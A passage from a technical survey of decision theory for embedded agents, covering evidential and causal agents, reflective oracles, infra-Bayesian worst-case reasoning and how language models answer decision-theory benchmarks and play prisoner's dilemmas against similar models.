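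Everitt and colleagues also give an example meant to make the two evidential agents choose differently. Half of all agents have a parasite that makes them fond of kittens and, if untreated, lowers their utility by 10. A doctor can remove it, but treatment lowers utility by 4. If they skip the doctor, healthy agents always meet a kitten and infected agents meet one 20% of the time. Petting the kitten adds 1, and 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones pet it. Both evidential agents plan not to pet it. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan not to pet as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't go.

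This difference depends on an oddity in the model. Agents that meet no kitten still make a second, meaningless choice, and the model assigns a probability of only one half to the choice the plan prescribes. This halves the weight of infected agents that meet no kitten. Without the halving, the policy-evidential value is about −5.1, and this agent sees the doctor too.

The causal agent's choices depend on which uncertainty the model places in the hidden state. One can rewrite any model so that it has a single hidden state and treats all other uncertainty as chance. This leaves the evidential agents' choices unchanged but makes the causal agent act exactly as the action-evidential agent does. The modeler therefore has to decide what belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for this.

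### The grain-of-truth problem

So far the agent has had a correct model. An agent that must learn its model needs a prior with a grain of truth, which means it gives positive probability to the true world. This is hard to arrange when that world contains other agents of the same kind. AIXI is not computable, so a world with a second AIXI is not among AIXI's hypotheses, and the guarantee about its predictions no longer applies.

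Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if every player in a repeated game has a grain of truth about the others' strategies and responds optimally to its beliefs, the players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their example starts with the set of policies that cooperate up to some round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these policies is also in the set, so two agents who each expect the other to use a policy from the set can both be right. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set. Adding that response changes what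 the other agent believes, and therefore its best response, which may again be missing. The set therefore has to contain the best responses to beliefs about its own policies.

### Reflective oracles

The solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. One can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if the program consults the same oracle.

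A reflective oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above $p$, it must answer correctly if the true probability is above or below $p$, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong, because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal odds, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed. The coin toss in Death in Damascus similarly removes a conflict between a prediction and a choice.

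If a program might run forever without any output, the oracle may also assign the missing probability to either answer, as long as it does so consistently.

Leike and colleagues use every environment that a program with access to such an oracle can simulate as a hypothesis. They prove that the Bayesian average over this set is also in the set. A companion set of policies contains every computable policy and the optimal policies for Bayesian agents with a wide range of priors, so these agents' priors can contain a grain of truth about each other. When the agents know the rules of the game, they approach a Nash equilibrium.

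When the agents also have to learn the rules, an agent may forever avoid an action that it wrongly thinks is disastrous. Leike and colleagues show that agents still converge if they use Thompson sampling, in which they draw a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and act on it for a while.

The oracle isn't computable, but Leike and colleagues describe a program that approximates one. It tries longer and more precise tables of answers and backtracks when a table turns out to be inconsistent. Every answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell when it has.

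Cole Wyeth and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning indefinitely far ahead. Self-AIXI's convergence to optimal play depends partly on whether its own policy is among the policies it considers. Its inventors had left open whether this was possible, and Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to prove that it is. But Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the world, so it can't treat its own choice as evidence of what a copy will do. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium.

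### Choices as evidence about the universe

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two sets of beliefs. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives a probability for the agent's next action, $\lambda(a \mid h)$, as well as for the percept that follows. Considering an action therefore changes the weights of the universes:

$$w(\lambda \mid h,a) = \frac{w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

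Here $\rho$ is the weighted average over all universes. The agent predicts the next percept with the new weights. It chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, which Meulemans and colleagues call an embedded best response. This is the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, applied to a learning agent.

In a game where the players act at the same time, an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents choose, even if no player's move influences another's in any universe. This happens when the agent is unsure which universe it is in and similar agents act alike in many of the likely ones. If the prior treats the agent's policy and the rest of the world as independent, the choice provides no such evidence, and an agent that plans fully acts as an ordinary Bayesian agent would.

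A preference for simple hypotheses favors such links. Describing two unrelated agents whose programs are each 1,000 bits long takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior always makes the policy and the rest of the world dependent, and that this dependence can be arbitrarily strong for particular pairs. These results hold for any universal programming language used to measure simplicity, but they don't determine how strongly a given agent should connect its choice with a given opponent's.

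### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before. Each cares only about the current round, so the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices. The agents are copies but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior over policies.

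As copies, they always make the same move. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

$$c_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

because two independent policies would both have to defect by chance, while copies need only one such policy between them. If the other is a copy, cooperating gains 1, since it brings 2 instead of 1. If not, it costs 1. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore $c_k - (1 - c_k) = 2c_k - 1$, and the agents cooperate once $c_k$ exceeds one half.

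For example, suppose $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 5% of policies always defect, while the others are equally likely to cooperate or defect in each round. Then $c_k$ is 0.40 after three rounds of mutual defection and 0.504 after four. Both agents cooperate in the fifth round, which makes it even more likely that they are copies, so they cooperate from then on. With $\alpha$ = 0.04, $c_k$ never rises above 0.455, and they defect forever.

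Functional decision theory gave the same threshold of one half for an opponent that may or may not compute the agent's function. But the embedded agent doesn't need a theory of when two programs are the same, because it learns from experience how often the other player acts as it does. It therefore can't tell a shared function from a shared habit, and would cooperate in either case if the correlation were strong enough.

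### Embedded equilibria and convergence

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. In the approximate version, the probabilities may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ in total.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents approach such an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, on the following assumptions:

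- Each agent sees every move and knows its own payoffs.
- Each agent's prior has a grain of truth about the universe that contains it and the other agents.
- Each agent gives every action a positive probability after every history.
- Each agent always computes an exact best response.

Then, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a round after which, with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the agents' policies and beliefs form an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. In the twin example, permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both such equilibria.

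The agents' beliefs about moves that nobody makes may still disagree. An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom with a shared distribution $q$ over the universes that count as possible. If $v$ is the universe that the agents' actual policies produce, each agent evaluates an action by

$$p(e \mid h,a) = \begin{cases} v(e \mid h,a) & \text{if } v(h,a) > 0 \\ q(e \mid h,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

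and its policy must be a best response to $p$. If all the agents use the same mixture $\rho$, their play comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

Whether mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium depends on $q$. Suppose both twins are certain to cooperate. If $q$ allows only (cooperate, cooperate) and (defect, defect), defecting would bring 1 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If $q$ holds the other player's policy fixed, defecting would bring 3, so it is not. The choice between these two versions of $q$ is the dispute between EDT and CDT, which the definition of embedded equilibrium doesn't resolve.

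### Does self-prediction make an agent evidential?

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that evidential reasoning is the rational way for an embedded agent to choose. Their theorems don't establish this, because the evidential rule is part of the agent's definition. Meulemans and colleagues chose the rule because it can lead to cooperation and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities, not the effects of interventions. A causal agent could use the same universes but leave their weights unchanged when it considers an action, and it would then defect against its twin.

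Cooperation doesn't prove that an agent is evidential either, because an agent can also cooperate if it believes its own moves cause its opponent's. Meulemans and colleagues find it hard to justify giving that belief much prior weight, whereas a universe with two identical agents is simple. But "the other player does what I do" also takes very few bits to write down, so simplicity alone may not distinguish the two hypotheses.

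An agent that follows the evidential rule can also fail in the same ways as EDT. Without the doctor, the kitten problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, and the agent refrains from petting the kitten. It may refuse free information, as in Newcomb's problem with looking, and it pays the blackmailer in XOR blackmail.

Learning only partly reduces these failures. If the agent's prior has a grain of truth, its predictions of its own behavior become accurate, so taking its usual action no longer gives it new information. But it can still treat actions it doesn't take as evidence of something bad.

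### Actions the agent is sure it won't take

The conditional probabilities after $a$ are undefined if $\rho(a \mid h)$ is zero, and agents that can prove what they will do face a similar problem. Requiring every action to have positive probability solves this formally. Meulemans and colleagues point out that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

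However, the random universe may determine what the agent expects from an unlikely action. Suppose an agent assigns 99.9% probability to a universe in which it and its twin both cooperate, and 0.1% to the random universe. If it considers defecting, it rules out the first universe. In the random one, the twin cooperates half the time, so defecting has an expected payoff of 2. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.9995, so the agent defects, although it was almost certain that both would cooperate.

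Moving 0.1% of the prior's weight from the first universe to a third, in which both twins defect, makes the agent cooperate. Conditional on defecting, this third universe is twice as likely as the random one, so defecting is worth only 1.33. The positive probabilities make the comparison well defined, but whether its result is sensible can depend on how the prior divides a tiny fraction of its weight.

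Experience may never correct such beliefs, because an agent that expects disaster from every departure from its policy will not depart from it, much as the earlier agent kept taking five dollars because a bet was never settled. In a general environment, where the agent must also learn the rewards, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore rules out very little unless the agents explore or have reasonable priors.

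A simplicity prior doesn't guarantee reasonable beliefs, even when it has a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues show this for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and otherwise rely on their predictions of themselves. They construct a computable environment and a programming language for measuring simplicity that together keep the agent from ever reaching its best response. The same failure affects Self-AIXI.

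### What remains without an oracle

The convergence theorem doesn't mention an oracle, but its grain-of-truth assumption has to be met somehow. In the twin example, a small set of policies meets it because the agents' eventual behavior is simple enough to be in the set. The proof that simplicity priors link an agent to its world also works for ordinary programs, and agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead fail in that setting too.

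The general result does not hold. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies how AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent. One agent in the paper, joint AIXI, has a single simplicity prior over sequences of actions and percepts but no oracle. Its hypotheses do not include its own behavior, which is too complex, and it never learns to predict some sequences.

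Meulemans and colleagues restore the grain of truth with either a reflective oracle or a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. The new oracle ignores programs that never produce an output, instead of assigning their missing probability arbitrarily. In exchange, an agent may consult the oracle a limited number of times per action, so the agent can only approximate an optimal plan. A logical inductor can assign probabilities to its own future outputs without any oracle, but the convergence theorem for embedded agents doesn't cover logical inductors.

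Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in neural networks that predict both actions and observations, since such a network returns a prediction without simulating an endless chain of agents predicting each other. To have a grain of truth, however, the network would also need to be able to represent the behavior of agents that plan with its own predictions, and training would have to find that representation. The theorems give no reason to expect that either condition will be met.

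## Worst-case reasoning: infra-Bayesian agents

The guarantees for Bayesian agents depend on a grain of truth, and an agent inside the world it studies usually can't have one. A full description of that world would include the agent and anything more complex than the agent. No program can run a simulation that needs more computing power than it has, so every hypothesis the agent can use is false.

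Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how badly a learner can then do. The learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, so its probability for heads is roughly the share of heads so far. If the coin strictly alternates, the prediction settles near one half, which is tolerable. But if the coin lands one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each run giving a probability of about two-thirds to the side that has just come up, and the next run contains only the other side. More data never fixes this, because no fixed bias describes the coin.

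### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this problem. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa) allows a hypothesis to leave most of the world undescribed. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" leaves the remaining bits open. It corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which every other bit is 0, and it can be true even if the remaining bits come from something too complex to model.

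The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of such a set, a kind of uncertainty called Knightian after the economist Frank Knight. It scores each policy by its lowest expected utility across the members of the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega can predict both the truth and what the agent would say, and it asks a question the agent would get wrong if there is one. The agent can decline, or answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who thinks his answer has no influence on the truth or on Omega's choice always finds one answer at least 50% likely, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by answering. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25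 × $1.10 = $0.475.

An infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about how Omega picks the question. Whatever answers the agent would give, its set of distributions includes one in which Omega picks against them, so answering has a worst-case value of −0.475 and the agent declines.

The Bayesian makes much the same mistake as the CDT buyer who pays a dollar for a box that is probably empty. If he treated his answer as evidence about which question Omega had picked, he could decline too. Gelb acknowledges that the Bayesian could give up his causal assumption, but thinks this would commit him to an odd picture of the world. The example therefore seems to count more against combining Bayesian beliefs with causal reasoning than against Bayesian beliefs alone.

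### Why the agent keeps value from ruled-out branches

Updating every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule can make an agent abandon a good plan. To prevent this, each member of the set carries an extra number. An affine measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda \ge 0$ is its weight, and $b \ge 0$ is an offset that records value from branches the agent has ruled out. If $f$ gives the total reward of each history, the measure's value for $f$ is

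$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

and the lower expectation over a set $\Psi$ of such measures is

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{a \in \Psi} a(f)$$

Kosoy and Appel give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In a world called Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In a world called Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which world it is in.

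Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" every time. This is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets the other branch, each answer is worth 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian update instead keeps what the agent would have earned after tails, weighted by the probability of tails. This is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The heads branch has a weight of 0.5, so the values are:

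| | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. In general, let $L$ be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and write $\mu(g)$ for the expected value of $g$ under $\mu$. The update is then

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b) \mapsto \big(\lambda\mu L,\ b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,f)\big)$$

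followed by a rescaling that doesn't affect which option is best. A Bayesian with a single distribution can ignore the offset because it adds the same amount to every option. With several measures, the offsets can differ and so change which world is the worst case.

*Belief functions and decision theory*, a later post in Kosoy and Appel's sequence, proves that an agent that updates this way ranks its remaining options as it would have ranked them beforehand. It is therefore as consistent as an updateless agent, even though it updates. However, its beliefs after an observation depend on its utility function and on what it would have done in the other branches. Anyone who objects to UDT because they think an agent should stop caring about outcomes it has ruled out will have the same objection here.

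### How the theory represents a predictor

The worlds in these sets respond only to actions, so Newcomb's problem doesn't seem to fit. Kosoy and Appel get around this by including one world for each policy that Omega might have predicted. If the agent ever acts against the prediction in its world, it goes to "Nirvana" and gets an infinite reward. For Newcomb's problem, this gives:

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
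|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The worst case is always a world in which Omega predicted correctly, so the agent takes one box.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with a contradiction. If the agent acts against the prediction in some branch, that branch stops and its probability disappears, so the remaining probabilities can add up to less than 1. The post measures losses from 0 to 1 and takes the largest expected loss as the worst case. A branch that has disappeared adds no loss.

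In counterfactual mugging, winning 10,000 dollars has a loss of 0, paying 100 dollars has a loss of 1, and getting nothing has a loss of about 0.99. If the agent's policy is to pay and Omega predicted this, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If Omega instead predicted a refusal, the branch in which the agent pays disappears and the other contributes 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the worst case for paying is 0.5. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the loss is 0 if Omega predicted payment and 0.99 if it predicted refusal, so the worst case is 0.99. The agent therefore pays, as a UDT agent would and an EDT agent would not. The same method leads it to refuse in XOR blackmail, as an FDT agent would.

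*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes the theory as an approximation to functional decision theory that can run as code. The agent doesn't need to know which processes compute the same function as it does. But one of its hypotheses must describe how the predictor responds to each policy, and the agent must either learn that hypothesis or be given it.

### When the theory gets the wrong answer

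The contradiction method fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if Omega is perfect and fills box 2 only for agents that would take one box on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly predicts that such an agent would take both boxes, box 2 is empty and the agent never gets the chance to prove Omega wrong. The method therefore can't rule out this world, which is the worst case, so the agent expects box 2 to be empty whatever its policy. It has no reason to prefer leaving the $1,000 when box 2 is full.

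*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a condition called pseudocausality that rules out such cases. It requires that there be an optimal policy from which every worse policy departs in at least one situation that can arise under the worse policy. The transparent case fails this condition because someone who takes both boxes never sees a full one, so their behavior is always consistent with the optimal policy even though they do worse. If pseudocausality holds and the agent faces the problem repeatedly, policies that are optimal in the model approach the best possible result in the real problem as the agent gives more weight to the future.

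The condition holds again if Omega occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose Omega fills the box by mistake for 1% of the agents that would take both. In the world with the wrong prediction, an agent that would take one box has a 1% chance per round of seeing a full box and contradicting Omega. After 500 rounds, less than 1% of that world's probability is left, so that world no longer determines the worst case. But in a single round, the theory still gives no reason to take one box.

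The version with infinite reward can handle perfect predictors too, if it treats the chance of contradicting Omega as infinitely small but not zero. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that this version chooses the same policy as UDT when the agent knows how the environment depends on its policy. If the agent knows only a set of possibilities, it chooses the policy with the best worst case. The proof requires that choices in the distant future have little influence on the present. For example, it covers an Omega that fills the box if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts one-boxing forever.

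The post describes its list of solved problems as "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. A harder question is whether an agent with a broad prior would learn that hypothesis from repeated experience.

### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores a finite set of affine measures, calculates the lower expectation of each policy on a grid and follows the best one. When they gave it a single measure, its results in four bandit problems exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

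In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small box contains 1 dollar and the other contains 10 dollars if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor has accuracy $\alpha$. An agent that always takes one box earns $10\alpha$ on average. One that always takes both finds the 10 dollars with probability $1 - \alpha$, so it earns

$$11(1-\alpha) + \alpha = 11 - 10\alpha$$

One-boxing is better when $10\alpha > 11 - 10\alpha$, that is, when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. A policy of one-boxing with probability $p$ earns $11 - 10\alpha + p(20\alpha - 11)$, so mixing never beats the better of the two pure policies. In the simulations, the agent took one box above 55% accuracy and both boxes below it.

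Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they note, it had nothing to learn. Worst-case reasoning made no difference either, because with nothing left uncertain, the lower expectation equals the expected value. Any agent that scored whole policies with this table would have chosen the same way. EDT has the same 55% threshold. The result confirms that the program evaluates policies correctly, but it doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian learner could discover a predictor. In Kosoy and Appel's construction, by contrast, worst-case reasoning matches the prediction to the policy, even though each world responds only to actions.

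### What caution costs

Worst-case reasoning affects the results in Aryal and colleagues' "trap bandit". One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in this table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward:

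| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose that arm 99 times.

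The comparison also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. The regret figures imply that in a risky world the trap goes off in about 1% of pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull. The better arm's advantage is only 0.4, so a Bayesian that knew which arm was better would avoid that arm if it put the probability of a risky world above 4%. A prior of 50% would have made it cautious too. With Knightian uncertainty, the designer doesn't have to choose this probability, but the agent is just as cautious when the danger is very unlikely.

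Another of their experiments shows why such an agent may not learn from good results. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process may change both probabilities every round. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, even if the first has given more reward so far. This makes sense against an opponent that might be baiting it, but it wastes reward if the probabilities never change. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also start with the second arm.

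### Is the theory too pessimistic?

Critics object that the worst case can be very far from anything likely. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be absurd to plan every action around that. Proponents reply that an infra-Bayesian agent can have an ordinary prior over many hypotheses and use worst-case reasoning only within each one. One hypothesis might cap the probability of a stroke at a tiny number. The agent could learn that this cap holds, plan accordingly, and assume the worst only about what it can't learn.

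They also defend assuming the worst case because it provides guarantees. *Belief functions and decision theory* calls a collection of hypotheses learnable if some policy eventually does about as well in each hypothesis's worst case as a policy designed for that hypothesis. An agent that plans optimally with a prior over a learnable collection will also do this well. If the real world has a property that one of the hypotheses describes, the agent eventually earns at least what it could have guaranteed by knowing that property from the start. Assuming the best case would give no comparable guarantee.

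This answers the simplest form of the charge, but if the hypotheses behind the guarantee are too vague, the agent can satisfy it while getting very little reward, as in the safe worlds of the trap bandit. One critic suspects that useful hypotheses would have to be almost as detailed as the complete descriptions that Bayesian agents need. Nobody has yet shown on a realistic problem that much simpler hypotheses are enough.

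Recent theory has made the framework easier to apply to decisions with several steps. Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began in 2025, covers Markov decision processes in which each action has a set of possible transition probabilities. Such a model can merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones and still guarantee a minimum level of performance in the detailed world. The sequence gives an algorithm for finding the best policy over a finite number of steps and describes known bounds on regret.

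Aryal and colleagues' program doesn't yet handle problems with several steps, and it works only with small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes. Their bounds on its regret still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so they don't guarantee that its average loss per round will shrink with experience.

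## Decision theory in language models and the effect of their training

Language models differ from the learners in earlier sections because their training data includes writing about decision theory. A model can work out what CDT recommends, argue about whether CDT is correct, and make its own choice in Newcomb's problem. A philosophy student may know that EDT recommends taking one box, think EDT is mistaken, and still take one box when money is at stake. Likewise, tests of what a model knows reveal little about which theory it favors, and its opinions may be a poor guide to how it acts.

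### Knowledge and opinion in DTBench

DTBench, the best-known test in this area, covers what models know and think about decision theory, but not how they act. It contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of them test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a certain case. Random guessing gets 40% of these right. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect reasoner should score close to 100%.

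The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. They have no agreed answers, so the usual score is the share of a model's answers that match EDT's recommendation. Both types of question can be about the same case. For example, in XOR blackmail, "What would EDT do?" has a correct answer, which is to pay, while "Should the agent pay?" is about the model's own view.

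Oesterheld and his coauthors published the dataset in 2024 and found that models with higher capability scores also tended to agree more with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes the same pattern among the company's recent models. When Anthropic let models use more computation on an answer, they also understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often.

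Later in 2026, some of the DTBench team compared models from different developers. The correlation between capability and agreement with EDT was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Across all developers it was about 0.8, and leaving out Anthropic's models lowered it only to 0.78, so the trend is not limited to one company.

### Why might abler models favor EDT?

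Among Anthropic's flagship models, agreement with EDT correlated as closely with release date as with capability, so anything else that changed steadily across releases could explain the trend equally well.

One possible explanation is that all models lean towards EDT to the same degree, and more capable ones are better at working out which answer EDT favors. DTBench tested this by comparing models' answers to attitude and capability questions about the same scenario. A model's general capability still helped predict its attitude after controlling for its understanding of that scenario, so better understanding of the individual cases doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

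Another explanation is the training data. Many users of LessWrong reject CDT, and newer models may have learned more from the forum or from text it influenced. These opinions could also spread to other developers' models if they are trained on Claude's answers. This explanation fits the correlation with release date, but it fits less well with Anthropic's finding that the same model moves towards EDT when it reasons for longer. Longer reasoning may also give a model more opportunity to recall what it has read, however. DTBench tested for an effect of reasoning effort in the newest models, but the results were too noisy to interpret.

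It is also possible that the arguments against CDT are good and more capable models are better at following them. The trend can't establish this, because a model that had absorbed the opinions of a well-informed minority would give much the same answers.

Anthropic cites an argument by Alex Mallen that reinforcement learning may favor CDT over EDT, because many algorithms select actions that cause high reward. This agrees with the earlier results for value learners, which settle only on ratifiable policies. But most of a language model's training tasks probably contain no predictor and no copy of the model. In such tasks EDT and CDT recommend the same action, so the reward gives neither an advantage.

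### EDT or FDT?

A model that followed FDT would get nearly the same attitude score on DTBench as one that followed EDT, because both theories recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with an exact copy. Many defenders of EDT use the tickle reply to argue that their theory, like FDT, permits smoking in realistic versions of the smoking lesion. DTBench therefore includes very few such questions, as its makers explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card for an earlier Claude model. A few other questions, including Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, do distinguish FDT from an EDT agent that updates on its observations.

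The review suggests that the trend towards EDT is really a trend towards something like FDT. Anthropic's transcripts give this some support. In 102 of them, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10 of those.

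Only those 12 cases distinguish the theories, and Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends, so it relied on the model's own account. In the transcript about XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 refused to pay. But it recognized the problem, named Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and noted that the expected answer was "No", so it may have been repeating the published answer as much as giving its own. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected its answer.

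Emery Cooper, one of DTBench's makers, looked at the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. There were 17, excluding questions that also measure something else. Cooper judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain why the model departed from EDT on those. One of the 13 has the structure of the smoking lesion problem. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, which neither FDT nor EDT with the tickle reply recommends.

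The questions Cooper set aside show how hard it is to measure an attitude. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's training method will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model has to decide whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as agreement with CDT. But someone who rejects CDT might also think the assistant has no duty to warn her.

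When researchers asked which decision theory is correct, without limiting the choice to EDT and CDT, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 of its answers.

### Games against a similar model

A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem matters in practice mainly if it affects how the model treats other models. Many AI agents run on the same few models, so an agent will often deal with another that reasons much as it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied this with nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and collected ten answers at each level.

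| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, so the score had a large effect on most of them. The individual percentages are rough because each level had only ten answers. Seven cooperative answers out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

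The six models in the first row reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. This may be because many models, in their written reasoning, took the score $X$ as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and most often assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, cooperating is then worth $2X$ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice from theirs, as in the earlier case of the imperfect copy, where cooperation is better only above 75%. Since the scores went up in steps of 10, these assumptions predict a switch at 60% or 80%, the ends of the range that Kundu and colleagues observed.

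GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as a causal decision theorist would. It treated the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, and defected even at 100%.

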